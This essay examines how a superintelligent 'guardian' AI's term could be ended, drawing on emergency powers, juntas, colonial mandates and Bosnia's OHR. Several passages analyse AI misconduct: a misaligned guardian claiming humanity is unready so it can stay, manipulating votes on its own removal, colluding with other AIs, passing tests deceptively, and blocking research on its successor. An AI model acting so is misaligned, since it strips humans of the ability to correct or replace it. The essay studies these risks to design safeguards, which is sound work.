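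Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president must give public notice when declaring an emergency, and the emergency lapses after a year by default, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. To renew it, the president publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and sends it to Congress before the anniversary. Congress doesn't have to approve the renewal. To end an emergency that the president wants to keep, Congress has to pass a resolution that the president can veto.

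Presidents have renewed many national emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, with 48 of those emergencies then in force. The count includes an emergency about drug cartels, which the president renewed together with the one at the southern border in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergencies With Respect to the Southern Border* (2026).

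The oldest US national emergency still in force was declared on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and has lasted more than 47 years. The latest renewal is the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), a notice of four short paragraphs. The president's stated reasons are that relations with Iran have not yet returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements they made in January 1981. Both are probably true, but they could easily still be true in 2050, and they have little to do with what people ordinarily call an emergency.

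The Brennan Center's list also includes an emergency declared in 2003 to protect a development fund for Iraq. In 2014 the president ended the order's main provisions but left the emergency in place, and presidents have renewed it ever since. Six of the 91 declarations are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Congress had written an expiry date into its export law, but each time the law expired, a president got round the limit by declaring an emergency to keep the rules in force.

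Most of the 48 emergencies, however, are the legal basis for economic sanctions, such as freezing the assets of foreign officials. Many of those sanctions may be good policy, and a president who let them lapse would get nothing in return. Presidents also end emergencies when they want to. The one on apartheid South Africa lasted from 1985 to 1991. The one on Burma ended in 2016, though a new one followed the coup there in 2021.

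The default rule works when nobody cares about keeping an emergency going. The list shows neither a renewal nor a termination for the 2009 swine flu emergency, so it seems to have ended because no president renewed it. But the rule fails if everyone with power ignores a lapse. In 2018, one of the two Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months because the president renewed it late, and presidents have gone on renewing it as though the gap had never happened.

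Congress has rarely ended an emergency. The only one on the list that it ended is the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Congress voted in 2019 to end the border emergency, but the president vetoed the resolution. He renewed that emergency in January 2021, and it ended five days later when a new president took office. The president who had first declared it did so again when he returned to office in January 2025.

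Under the Act, an emergency continues only if the president signs a renewal each year, whereas before 1976 it continued by default. The signature makes each decision public, and some constitutions go further by requiring a larger majority for each extension. But in the United States, the president who uses the powers also decides whether to renew them. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Eleven of the 91 declarations date from the seventeen months after January 2025.

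A guardian's term could fail in the same undramatic way. Suppose the guardian has run well for ten years and a council of governments must decide whether to extend its term for another ten. Each government is used to cheap security, and none wants to be responsible for what follows a lapse. Rost describes a similar process in which legislatures see a superintelligence doing its first job well and give it more jobs, one democratic vote at a time. Each vote could be reasonable even if nobody would have agreed to the combined result at the start.

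### Generals who promise elections

Soldiers who seize power and promise to give it back are a harsher test of a fixed date than presidents, who at least leave office themselves, because often only the soldiers' own word binds them to the date.

Coup-makers now commonly promise that their rule will be temporary. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo examined the formal statements they issued after overthrowing democracies. According to Bermeo's *Supplemental Material* (2016), coup-makers promised elections and a return to democracy in 7 of 21 such statements before 1989 and in 11 of 13 afterwards. One reason may be that such promises help juntas. In *Our rule is only temporary* (2023), Yukawa, Fujita and colleagues built a dataset of juntas' statements and found that since the Cold War a promise of temporary rule has reduced both protests at home and hostile reactions abroad. A junta gets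 this benefit immediately, whether or not it means to leave. The same would apply to an AI company that announced a temporary guardian.

The best evidence on whether coup leaders keep their promises to hold elections shows whether and when a vote took place, but not whether it came on the promised date. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) followed twelve coups between 1990 and 2012 whose leaders had promised elections, though the number may be eleven, since the supplement classes Fiji's coup of 2000 as one that promised nothing. All but one eventually led to a vote. The exception was Haiti, where it took a foreign intervention to restore the elected president. Honduras voted five months after its coup, while Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji took more than six years.

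Those figures depend on which elections count. Gambia's junta held votes in 1996 and 1997, two and three years after its coup, but Bermeo calls them shams and counts the 2001 election, which foreign observers accepted. A junta that cared only about the date could have claimed that the 1996 vote kept its promise.

Even the acceptable elections often changed little. The coup-makers or their favoured candidates won half of them. In Fiji, Frank Bainimarama led the 2006 coup, ruled by decree for over seven years and then won the 2014 election with 59% of the vote. Among the countries that voted, Bermeo found a substantial gain in political freedom only in Lesotho.

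In The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* (2023), the political scientist Sebastian Elischer used a stricter test, counting a junta as having withdrawn only if it neither took part in the election nor interfered with it. By that test, juntas withdrew in half of 32 cases worldwide between 1989 and 2017. His figure is more relevant to an AI guardian than a count of elections held, because a count would include a vote on the AI's future even if the AI had shaped what every voter knew about the question.

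The record has since got worse, at least in Africa. Powell (2024), in *The Return of Military Regimes*, found that African armies used to hand formal power to a civilian quickly, even when an officer planned to run for president later. None of the armies that had taken power since 2021 had left by November 2024. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025. Crowds often cheered these coups because they wanted the generals to remove a bad leader and then go back to barracks. In Myanmar, the generals declared a one-year state of emergency in 2021 and extended it several times (Inclusive Peace, *Trajectories Following Military Coups d'Etat*, 2025).

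Guinea's junta rewrote its own rules. Soldiers under Mamady Doumbouya took power in September 2021 and promised a return to civilian rule within three years, according to ADF's *Coups Rarely End With Smooth Road Back to Civilian Rule* (2023). Their transitional charter barred junta members from standing in the elections that would end the transition. Three years after the coup, they were still in power. In September 2025 voters approved a new constitution without the ban, and in December Doumbouya won the presidency. Formally, the transition had ended with an election, as promised. Thurston, in *Will We See the Gabon Model in the Central Sahel?*, remarks that coup-makers can now often keep the election in reserve until it suits them to hold it.

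In Bangladesh, by contrast, an interim government handed over power after an election. It had taken office under Muhammad Yunus, an economist, after protesters drove out the prime minister in August 2024. Yunus at first gave only a broad range of dates for an election, and the political parties pressed for a firmer one. In August 2025 he named February 2026. The vote took place that month, and the winner, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, took over the government. Yunus had no party machine or soldiers of his own, and the people who wanted to replace him were already organised and impatient.

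The Thai army officers who seized power in 2006 promised free elections, held them in December 2007 and let allies of the man they had overthrown win, as Bermeo describes. In early 2008, that promise would have counted as kept, but the army could still take power again. It did so in May 2014, this time without promising elections. People appointed by the junta then wrote the 2017 constitution, which gave more influence to institutions that had long been close to the military, according to The Loop's *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies*.

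### What went with leaving on time, and whether it would bind an AI

The people who left on time generally couldn't have stayed without help. Cincinnatus depended on an army of farmers, and Yunus on the consent of soldiers and parties. Elischer found the same pattern in a closer study of twelve post-coup transitions in five countries. Support from the rest of the army mattered most. Juntas tended to stay when the coup served the army's interests, for instance by protecting its budget, because they could then count on its support. Otherwise they either didn't try to hold on or withdrew after meeting resistance in their own ranks. Public protest also helped get juntas to leave. Elischer detected no effect from dependence on foreign aid or membership of international bodies that forbid coups.

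This suggests that a treaty and sanctions might not be enough to make a guardian leave. It is also unclear what the equivalent of the reluctant colonels would be. A guardian made of many copies of one AI, all with the same goals, might be more united than any army in history. One made of several AIs from different developers could be more like a divided junta, in which some members refuse to accept an illegal extension. Rost suggests a similar arrangement, in which several systems check one another. It would work only if the AIs didn't find it easier to agree with each other than with the humans, which isn't guaranteed.

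The other supports Rost finds in Rome also look weak. Each requires people to watch the office-holder, judge its actions and punish it if necessary, and they might be unable to do any of these with a superintelligence. A general who overstays may face prison, exile or death. It isn't clear what the equivalent punishment would be for a guardian that controls the world's most powerful weapons, or whether it would care.

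An AI guardian might give up power more willingly than a general. Generals often cling to power because they have grown rich from it or because their successors might put them on trial, and an AI needn't have either motive. If its developers had succeeded in making it want to leave on the date, nobody would have to force it out. That would be a better guarantee than Rome ever had, but it would come from the AI's goals and not from the fixed term. A misaligned guardian could stay in power despite the same treaty.

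The default rule is easier to carry over from the human cases. The American experience suggests that authority should lapse unless it is renewed by someone other than the guardian or an office that benefits from keeping the guardian in power. Renewal should also carry some political risk for whoever grants it, such as a public vote they might lose. Guinea's charter suggests that nobody should be able to change the rule about the ending during the term by an easier procedure than the one that created it, although this probably wouldn't have stopped Sulla or Caesar either.

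A date can still be useful when nobody is strong enough to enforce it. People who disagree about whether the guardian has become dangerous can still agree that it is 1 March and that the guardian was supposed to stop on 28 February. In Bangladesh, a named month gave the parties a definite deadline to hold the government to. A missed date would be an unusually clear warning about a guardian, but it would be much more useful in year ten, when humans might still be able to act on it, than in year 200.

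## Ending when humanity is ready: what the condition could mean

A readiness condition means people don't have to guess in advance how long they will need the guardian, but somebody has to recognise when humanity is ready. With a condition like the one in Goertzel's 2012 article, which depends on how well humanity understands the Singularity, two sensible people with the same evidence could disagree for decades about whether humanity had met it.

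"Ready" can mean at least four things: that the danger has passed, that humans can manage it, that a trustworthy successor exists, or that people want the guardian gone. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so governments that sign a treaty lasting "until humanity is ready" may each mean something different.

### Four meanings, and how to test them

The danger has passed if the yearly chance of catastrophe would stay below an agreed level, such as one in a thousand, with nobody guarding against it. One possible measure is the number of projects each year that have both the intention and the means to build something forbidden. The condition is hardest to meet for superintelligence because, although a hostile government can fall, people who learn how to build a superintelligence will probably not lose that knowledge, and better chips and algorithms will make it easier to use.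 A guardian that has to stay until this danger has passed may therefore never leave.

Humans can manage the danger if their own institutions, without the guardian's help, would find and stop nearly every dangerous project in time. People could test this with surprise exercises, in which a trusted team sets up a harmless imitation of a forbidden project and a human agency has to find it. If the agency found 59 out of 59, the testers could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such projects. But with three real attempts a year, an agency that caught 95% would miss one about every seven years. It would have to pass about 9,000 exercises in a row to show, with the same confidence, that it would miss only one in a thousand years.

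Readiness is hard to judge when the threat keeps changing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that governments ban AI training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It cites a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring runs of that size. The paper gives this as one reason to restrict research as well as computing power. So an agency that passed every exercise in year 30 might fail in year 35 without having become any worse at its job.

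A trustworthy successor exists if some other AI or institution could do the guardian's work, or safely do something better, and the evidence for trusting it is at least as good as the evidence for trusting the guardian. One measure is a long record on tasks of increasing importance. Another is whether examiners who use the same tests on a mixed batch of AIs can pick out the ones that somebody has deliberately made untrustworthy. A successor clever enough to notice when it is being tested is harder to assess. It would behave well during the test whether or not it was trustworthy, so the examiners would learn little about what it would do with real power.

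It is also unclear why a trustworthy successor would take so long. According to the Nanny AI entry on GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested in 2012 that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. If they are right, people who could build a trustworthy guardian could build its trustworthy successor at about the same time and would have little reason to wait. If not, the guardian is presumably easier to build because its job is narrower or its intelligence more limited, and its good record is then weaker evidence about how an AI with neither limit would behave.

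The fourth meaning, that people want the guardian gone, is the easiest to measure. The test could be a vote to end its authority, for example by at least 60% in two free votes held two years apart, so that a brief change in mood doesn't decide the matter. But when Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, presented Goertzel's plan to a forum, a reader called jimrandomh pointed out that whether humans object to something depends more on its presentation, and on subtle factors that the AI could manipulate, than on the thing itself. Most people might also come to trust the AI so much that they wouldn't object to anything. Or voters who had never seen a dangerous project might decide that the guardian was unnecessary.

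Suppose that in year 60 a large majority votes to end the guardianship, and a month later the human agency fails its exercises badly. People who think the guardian's authority comes from consent would end it anyway, while those who think it comes from the size of the catastrophe would wait. More data about the agency wouldn't settle this, so the people writing the treaty have to decide in advance which kinds of readiness to require. If they require all four, a failure in any one could delay the ending indefinitely, but if they accept any one, a popular campaign could end the guardianship while the danger was at its worst.

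### When success hides the evidence

Suppose a guardian has served for fifty years and nothing terrible has happened. People would see this if the danger had passed, and they would see the same thing if the danger were as bad as ever and the guardian were good at its job. The argument can be laid out as follows:

1. A successful guardian stops dangerous projects before they do harm.
2. The best evidence on whether humanity still needs it is what would happen if it did nothing.
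3. Nobody can observe this while the guardian is succeeding.
4. Therefore nobody can confirm that humanity is ready until the guardian has stopped, when a wrong answer could be fatal.

Some invented numbers show how much evidence goes missing. Say people start out thinking it equally likely that the world is dangerous, with a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe if nobody guards it, or fairly safe, with a 0.1% chance. Fifty quiet years without a guardian would raise their confidence that the world is fairly safe from 50% to 93%. With a guardian that prevents 99% of catastrophes, fifty quiet years would raise it only to 51%. (I.e. they would have learned almost nothing. Then again, an unguarded humanity in the dangerous world would have only an 8% chance of getting through those fifty years.)

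The obvious reply, which undermines the third premise, is to count attempts instead of catastrophes. If the guardian logs every project that would otherwise have ended in disaster, fifty years with an empty log are as informative as fifty quiet years without a guardian, and much safer. This holds only if the log is accurate and people would make the same attempts without a guardian. They probably wouldn't, because a guardian that has stopped everyone for fifty years gives people good reason not to try, and the attempts might resume soon after it left.

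A better reply is to withdraw the guardian in stages that people can undo. For instance, the human agency could handle each new case for the first ninety days, with the guardian stepping in only if the agency failed. After twenty or thirty cases, people would have a fair idea of how the agency performs on real projects. This test would still be easier than working without the guardian, because the agency would know the guardian was there to catch its mistakes and would only get cases that could wait ninety days. The guardian would keep the faster cases throughout, such as a project that could produce a superintelligence in a week.

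So the argument is strongest against ending the guardianship when the danger has passed. It is weaker against ending it when humans can manage, because people can at least practise. It doesn't apply to ending it by a vote, although the voters will be short of the same evidence.

### Forbidding the research that would end the term

The same forum reader, jimrandomh, couldn't see how to reconcile two of the goals on Goertzel's list:

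1. The guardian must stop people from developing technology that threatens its work.
2. Its term ends when a more intelligent AI is ready to take over.
3. That AI would itself be a threatening technology, and preparing it would take research and prototypes.
4. Therefore the guardian must stop the work that would end its term.

The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the same discussion that the Nanny would probably bar only "unauthorized/unsupervised advancement". Goertzel's wording gives Shulman some support, because the mandate covers technologies that would threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals, and one of those goals is to cede control. A Nanny that blocked every possible successor could not meet that goal. But it could allow no research until year 190, on the grounds that ten years was enough, and it would be hard to show from the list of goals that it was wrong.

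Licensing removes the contradiction, but whoever grants the licences then controls how soon the term can end. If the guardian grants them, it can delay its own replacement by being careful, as it was built to be. If humans grant them, they will be running the most dangerous research in the world while monitored by an AI with orders to prevent such research, and they will need a rule for whether they or the AI prevails. Prototypes are also a problem, because a weak one might show very little about how the finished successor would behave and a strong one might be able to escape.

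One partial solution is to settle the research programme before the guardian starts work. The treaty could guarantee a licensed laboratory a certain amount of computing power each year and let the guardian close the laboratory only for specified reasons. That would at least stop the guardian from quietly cutting the research's resources.

A ban that humans enforce has a milder version of the same conflict. Scher and colleagues would stop research that advances AI towards superintelligence, but one of their candidate conditions for lifting the ban is a strong field of alignment research with years of success behind it. They try to keep the restriction narrow, and people could still use existing AIs, so alignment researchers would have something to study, but success with those AIs might not carry over to a superintelligence. Another candidate condition is a globally monitored project that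 develops AI with due caution, which is roughly an institutional version of Shulman's answer.

### Readiness as a pretext

Colonial governments often said that their subjects would become independent when they were ready. The United Nations General Assembly rejected this condition on 14 December 1960 in Resolution 1514, which passed by 89 votes to none with nine abstentions. The resolution called for a "speedy and unconditional end" to colonialism, and its third paragraph says that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

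A United Nations committee record gives an idea of what the Assembly was rejecting. Iran's delegate, Rahnema, recalled that for some years several powers from outside Africa and Asia had wanted independence to depend on reaching a certain economic, social and educational level, a view Iran had never accepted.

The case against readiness tests rests on four premises. The ruler usually has a large say in applying the test, and gains from a finding of "not yet". The ruler also runs the schools, the civil service and the budget, and so can keep people unready. Finally, no society is ever ready in every respect, so anyone who looks for a shortcoming will find one. Together these premises imply that a ruler can use a readiness test to postpone freedom for ever without lying. Many supporters of the resolution would have added that people have a right to govern themselves whether or not they do it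 well, which would make even an honest and accurate test irrelevant.

Most of this applies directly to an AI guardian. It would have more influence over what people learn to do than any colonial governor had, and it could always find another skill they lacked. Richard Kennaway, another reader of Althaus's post, gave a more everyday example of how the right time to end something may never come. Britain's income tax dates from 1842, when it was meant to be temporary. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

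Defenders of a readiness test can reply that the fifth premise is much weaker here. A newly independent country that governed itself badly would mainly harm its own people, who had claimed the right to take that chance. Dismissing the guardian too early could harm everyone, including the 40% who had voted to keep it and all the children, who had no vote. Colonial rulers also tended to mistake prejudice for evidence, whereas a readiness test for humanity could use evidence that people can check. For example, they could hide a data centre and see whether a human agency finds it.

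The reply is fairly convincing for a guardian that only stops a few kinds of project, since people under it would govern themselves in most other ways. It is much less convincing for Goertzel's Nanny, which would also run a good part of the economy. The reply also addresses only the fifth premise. The first four are about the abuse of tests, and a test that protects everyone from extinction is at least as easy to abuse as one that protects a colony from bad government, since few people would want to argue with it.

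### Iraq and Kosovo

In 1931, while Britain was governing Iraq under a League of Nations mandate, the League's Council approved five readiness conditions for ending any mandate. Mandates were a form of supervised rule that was supposed to last until a territory could stand alone. The territory needed a settled government that could run essential services, the ability to maintain its independence and borders, the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory, enough money for the ordinary needs of government, and laws and courts that provided equal justice for all. It also had to give guarantees, including for the protection of minorities.

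Several of these tests are measurable. An observer can check a budget or count the districts that the police are afraid to enter. But in 1929, two years before the League wrote the tests, Britain had promised to support Iraq's entry into the League in 1932. The British wanted to cut their costs while keeping their air bases, which a 1930 treaty allowed them to do. Their High Commissioner assured the League's Mandates Commission that Britain would bear moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of its confidence. Iraq made the required declaration about minorities and joined the League on 3 October 1932.

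Ten months later, Iraqi soldiers and tribesmen massacred Assyrians, a Christian minority, in and around the town of Simele. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to several thousand. Bakr Sidqi, the general in command, led a coup in 1936. After another coup in 1941, Britain invaded and occupied the country again.

British help hid evidence about whether Iraq could pass the test of keeping the peace. In 1932, when Iraqi troops got into difficulty against Kurdish rebels in Barzan, British aircraft bombed the rebels to support the troops. Iraq looked able to keep order partly because the departing British were still keeping it. The case also complicates the argument behind Resolution 1514, because a ruler tired of paying can use a readiness test to leave too early. This doesn't show that Iraqis would have been better off under a longer mandate, and many of them had wanted the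 mandate to end years before.

In Kosovo, the international administrators changed their minds about the test of readiness partway through. The United Nations had governed the territory since 1999, after NATO's war with Serbia. Most of the population was Albanian and wanted independence, which Serbia opposed. In 2002 the head of the UN mission, Michael Steiner, introduced a policy that became known as "standards before status", under which Kosovo had to make progress on eight standards before anyone would discuss whether it should be independent. The standards covered democratic institutions, the rule of law, freedom of movement, the return of refugees and the rights of minorities, the economy, property rights, talks with Belgrade, and the future of a civil emergency force formed from the Albanian guerrilla army.

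Officials later turned the standards into a long plan with detailed targets, so incentives were a bigger problem than measurement. The standards called for talks with Belgrade and the return of Serb refugees. Belgrade opposed independence, and it could help keep the standards from being met by refusing to talk or by advising refugees not to return. Albanians, meanwhile, came to see the list as a way of putting off the question of independence.

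Riots across Kosovo in March 2004 killed nineteen people and drove thousands, most of them Serbs, from their homes. The UN asked Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat, to review the policy, and he advised replacing it with a shorter list of priorities. In a second review in 2005, he found uneven progress on the standards but recommended starting talks on status anyway, because waiting was unlikely to bring a better moment. The Security Council agreed.

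Eide may well have been right that delay had become more dangerous than a decision. But Kosovo had failed the standard on minorities about as badly as it could, and the failure helped to bring the talks forward. People who wanted a guardian to leave could learn from this to cause so much trouble that staying was no longer worthwhile.

### Bosnia's seven requirements

On 26 February 2008, diplomats met in Brussels to decide when to end the international guardianship of Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Dayton Agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, had created an Office of the High Representative. The High Representative can impose laws and remove public officials (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026). The Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international bodies, oversees the office through a Steering Board.

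The Office of the High Representative (OHR) was due to finish its work in June 2008, according to Agence Europe's *International community no longer sets date but conditions for closure of Office* (2008). At the Brussels meeting, the Steering Board replaced that date with five objectives and two conditions, now known as "5+2", which the Peace Implementation Council (2008) listed in its declaration. The OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026) covers the situation up to April 2026.

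| Requirement | Measure named in 2008 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing state property between levels of government | An "acceptable and sustainable" solution | No progress |
| Defence property | An "acceptable and sustainable" solution | Unresolved |
| Completing the arbitration award for Brčko, a self-governing district | Completion of the award | Generally positive, with a new dispute |
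| Sound public finances | A permanent formula for sharing indirect taxes, and a National Fiscal Council | The council exists but could not meet; state institutions are on temporary financing |
| The rule of law | Two strategies and a law on aliens and asylum | Officials ignore court rulings; new laws on the courts are stuck |
| An association agreement with the European Union | Signature | Signed in June 2008 |
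| A positive assessment by the Steering Board | The Board's own judgement | Not given |

Bosnian politicians dealt with the most precise items quickly. In 2008 they signed the agreement with the European Union, created the Fiscal Council, and adopted both strategies and the law on aliens and asylum, but the office is still open nearly nineteen years later.

The High Representative now assesses the rule of law by whether the authorities obey the Constitutional Court, whether they prosecute high-level corruption, and whether parliament passes new laws on the courts and on the body that appoints judges. None of these was among the three measures named in 2008. In a sense this is moving the goalposts, but the original measures were poor ones. They were precise but too easy to meet on paper. A government can adopt a strategy for reforming justice and still ignore its highest court, and no sensible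 observer would call that an entrenched rule of law. The broader measures that replaced them may never be met in full.

The property question, by contrast, has a clear requirement. Parliament must pass a law that divides the property in line with the Constitutional Court's rulings. But the authorities in Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority part of the country, reject those rulings, and their parties voted down a proposed law in the 2025–26 session. When a requirement needs everybody's agreement, anyone who prefers the present situation to the alternative can veto it, even if they dislike both.

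Even small matters can hold up an objective. In Brčko, the government catering service of Republika Srpska has bought a building and asked to open a branch. The international supervisor objects because the award forbids either half of the country from exercising authority in the district. If each of the seven requirements independently had a 90% chance of being met at any given time, all seven would be met at once less than half the time.

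The final condition is the Steering Board's own positive assessment, based on full compliance with the Dayton Agreement. The declaration requires political leaders to avoid any rhetoric that would threaten the agreement, so one inflammatory speech could count against the whole country. The Board said that meeting all seven requirements would "facilitate transition", but it did not promise to close the office once they were met.

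The High Representative's powers also make it hard to tell what Bosnians could do without them. State budgets have been on time only five times in 25 years. In 2022 the High Representative decreed that temporary financing would continue automatically whenever there was no budget. This kept the state running but made failing to pass a budget much less painful, so nobody can now tell whether politicians would reach a deal if the money were about to run out. Some Bosnians have asked the High Representative to use his powers to unblock investment projects held up by the property dispute. If he imposed a full settlement of the dispute, he would complete an objective that was supposed to show that Bosnians could settle such things themselves.

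In May 2026 the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, announced his departure and called for the office to be phased out gradually according to "5+2" (OHR, *High Representative's Address to the United Nations Security Council*, 2026). The Steering Board couldn't agree on a successor. An American diplomat, Louis Crishock, has run the office on an acting basis since 1 July (Federalna, *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a*, 2026). The next report to the UN found no progress on "5+2" between April and October (Federalna, *Izvješće visokog predstavnika UN-u*, 2026). On 2 December Crishock said that the governments were still consulting about a permanent appointment (Federalna, *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a*, 2026).

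The outside powers have lost patience before the requirements have been completed. Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026) reports that the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, says the Union, like the United States, wants the office closed. Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports that in October Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords, proposed appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline. That would bring back the kind of deadline the Board gave up in 2008.

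### Lifting a ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control and "strong public buy-in". The first condition comes close to requiring that a trustworthy successor exist, or at least that scientists know how to build one, while the second is about what people want. Neither requires the danger to have passed, which makes sense, since the signatories see superintelligence as the danger.

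Expert consensus and public support are both measurable in principle. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly. Governments could repeat that survey every two years and treat a share under, say, 5% as a consensus. They could measure public support with polls or referendums.

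Both are also easy to move, because the statement gives no figures. "Broad" might mean 60% of scientists or 95%, and the answer could depend on whether "scientists" includes people whose employers would profit from lifting the ban. Opinion can also shift for bad reasons, such as a clever advertising campaign or ten years in which the ban kept anything from going wrong. A fixed number would prevent some of this, but it would also give lobbyists a target.

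The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes a halt that would last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. That would require robust solutions to the technical problems of making powerful AI safe, but the institute's researchers say they don't yet know what all of those problems are. Without a complete list, nobody can measure how close the field is to solving them.

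The institute's later draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is more specific. Besides the alignment field with a good record and the monitored project, it suggests requiring an established consensus that there are working methods for aligning superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI. World leaders might also add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power and international stability. These concerns are reasonable, but governments have been trying to solve unemployment for a long time, and a ban that stayed in place until they succeeded would be almost the same as a permanent one.

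Scher and colleagues accept that the ban might last for decades, and they want it to be possible to continue the ban even if leaders come to think a shorter one would do. They also recognise that it might end for a reason unrelated to readiness. If a secret project seemed likely to succeed despite the agreement, leaders might have to choose between letting it succeed and cancelling the agreement to build a superintelligence themselves. A guardian's mandate would likewise need to provide for failure, because a guardian that could no longer do its job ought to stop or change even if humanity was far from ready.

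The conditions would be fairly easy to change under the draft agreement. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the draft limits the number of parties needed to change it so that it can respond to events. This flexibility is useful while people are still discovering the problems, but it also means that two governments could drop a condition because they were in a hurry, or add one because they found the ban convenient.

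With a guardian, the second error is more worrying, because each added condition extends the term of something that may already be too strong to remove. As a compromise, the signatories could add conditions as they discover new problems, but each addition would expire after five years unless they adopted it again. They would probably renew a requirement that still mattered, and one kept out of habit would at least need new support every five years.

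## Who judges that the time has come

Unless the guardian's power ends automatically, someone has to decide whether humanity has met a readiness condition or whether to renew a fixed term. Who decides could easily matter more than the wording of the treaty. Given the same evidence, a guardian built to be cautious and a parliament tired of living under it might disagree by fifty years about when the guardian should give up power.

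The main candidates are the guardian itself, the people under it, a third party such as a court or another AI, and a mechanical test that ends the guardian's authority once certain measurements reach agreed values.

### The competence dilemma

The people under the guardian may seem the natural judges, since they have to live with the result. An awkward argument counts against them, and against the guardian too:

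1. If people are competent to judge whether they are ready, they are probably ready already, so their verdict comes late.
2. If they aren't competent to judge, their verdict carries little weight.
3. The guardian is competent to judge, but it has a stake in the answer.
4. Therefore neither can give a verdict that is both timely and trustworthy.

Judging readiness often takes different skills from managing the danger, although the first premise assumes they are the same. Someone who couldn't land an airliner can still count how many times a trainee has landed one safely in a simulator. Examiners testing whether a human agency can find a hidden data centre only have to hide one, which is easier. So people might learn to judge their readiness decades before they were ready, and correctly conclude until then that they weren't. The premise is more plausible when the judging is itself difficult.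 For example, a realistic exercise has to imitate a clever opponent, and examiners who underestimate the opponent will set exercises that are too easy.

The second premise conflates being good at judging with having the right to judge. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost discusses, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone who knows better is entitled to rule. A doctor may know better than you do whether you should have an operation, but you still decide. However, the law doesn't let patients make a choice they can't understand, so perhaps people need to be adequate judges, though not the best available. A patient also risks mainly her own life, and the right to decide is weaker when a mistake would kill people who voted the other way.

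The third premise is probably the strongest. A guardian can have a stake without being ambitious. If it cares only about preventing catastrophes, it has a reason to stay, because it can't prevent any after it leaves. The premise would fail for an AI that also cared about leaving on time, but its builders would have to know that they had made it care.

### The guardian as its own judge

The guardian would know more about the danger than anyone else. It would have seen every forbidden project, including those nobody else had heard of, and could predict better than any committee what would happen without it. If it were aligned and honest, its judgment about when to give up power would be the best available.

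An aligned guardian says "not yet" when humanity is unready, but a misaligned one that wants to stay in power says it whether or not humanity is ready. Suppose people think the guardian is 80% likely to be aligned and humanity is 50% likely to be ready. If the guardian says "not yet", they should lower their estimate that humanity is ready to 17% and raise their estimate that the guardian is misaligned from 20% to 33%. If they had instead started out thinking humanity was 86% likely to be ready, the same answer should raise their estimate of misalignment from 20% to 64%. "You are ready" is more believable because it goes against the guardian's apparent interest, though a misaligned guardian might say it if it expected a weak successor to be useful.

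The guardian could have the more modest role of advising on whether the time has come, without deciding it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is rational to delegate every possible decision to an AI only if its values are nearly perfectly aligned with yours and you trust its beliefs completely. It can be rational to delegate one kind of decision to a considerably less aligned AI. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster is far too timid, saying 60% when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain not to. Someone with no other information does better by letting this forecaster choose her bets on the weather. She would do better still by reading the forecast and choosing for herself, since she knows that 60% means rain.

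A cautious guardian could be useful in the same way. A rise in its published estimate of humanity's readiness from 20% to 40% over thirty years would be informative even if everyone thought both figures too low. But people would need to know the direction and size of the guardian's bias. They can learn this about weather forecasters from thousands of days of weather, but they would have no comparable record for a guardian.

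### Two boards that judged their own endings

Human institutions have sometimes been responsible for deciding when their own authority should end. In 1995, Washington, DC could not pay its bills, and Congress put its finances under a control board. The D.C. Code's *Control periods described* sets two conditions for ending control. The city must be able to borrow at reasonable interest rates, both short-term and long-term, and it must not have spent more than it received for four consecutive fiscal years. The board itself certifies that the city has met these conditions, after consulting the Inspector General.

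The board left on schedule. The city had an accumulated deficit of $518 million in 1996 and then ran four surpluses in a row, according to Mihm (2001), in *Oversight in the Post-Control Board Period*. When an audit confirmed the fourth in January 2001, city officials cheered and declared the board dead, but the law kept it in place until the fiscal year ended on 30 September, as The Common Denominator's *Despite audit, control board remains* (2001) explained. DCWatch's *DC Financial Responsibility and Management Assistance Authority (The Control Board)* lists letters that a member of Congress and the city's leaders exchanged that May about extending the board's powers. Browne (2001), in *Control board exits*, describes campaigners drinking champagne outside the board's offices when it left.

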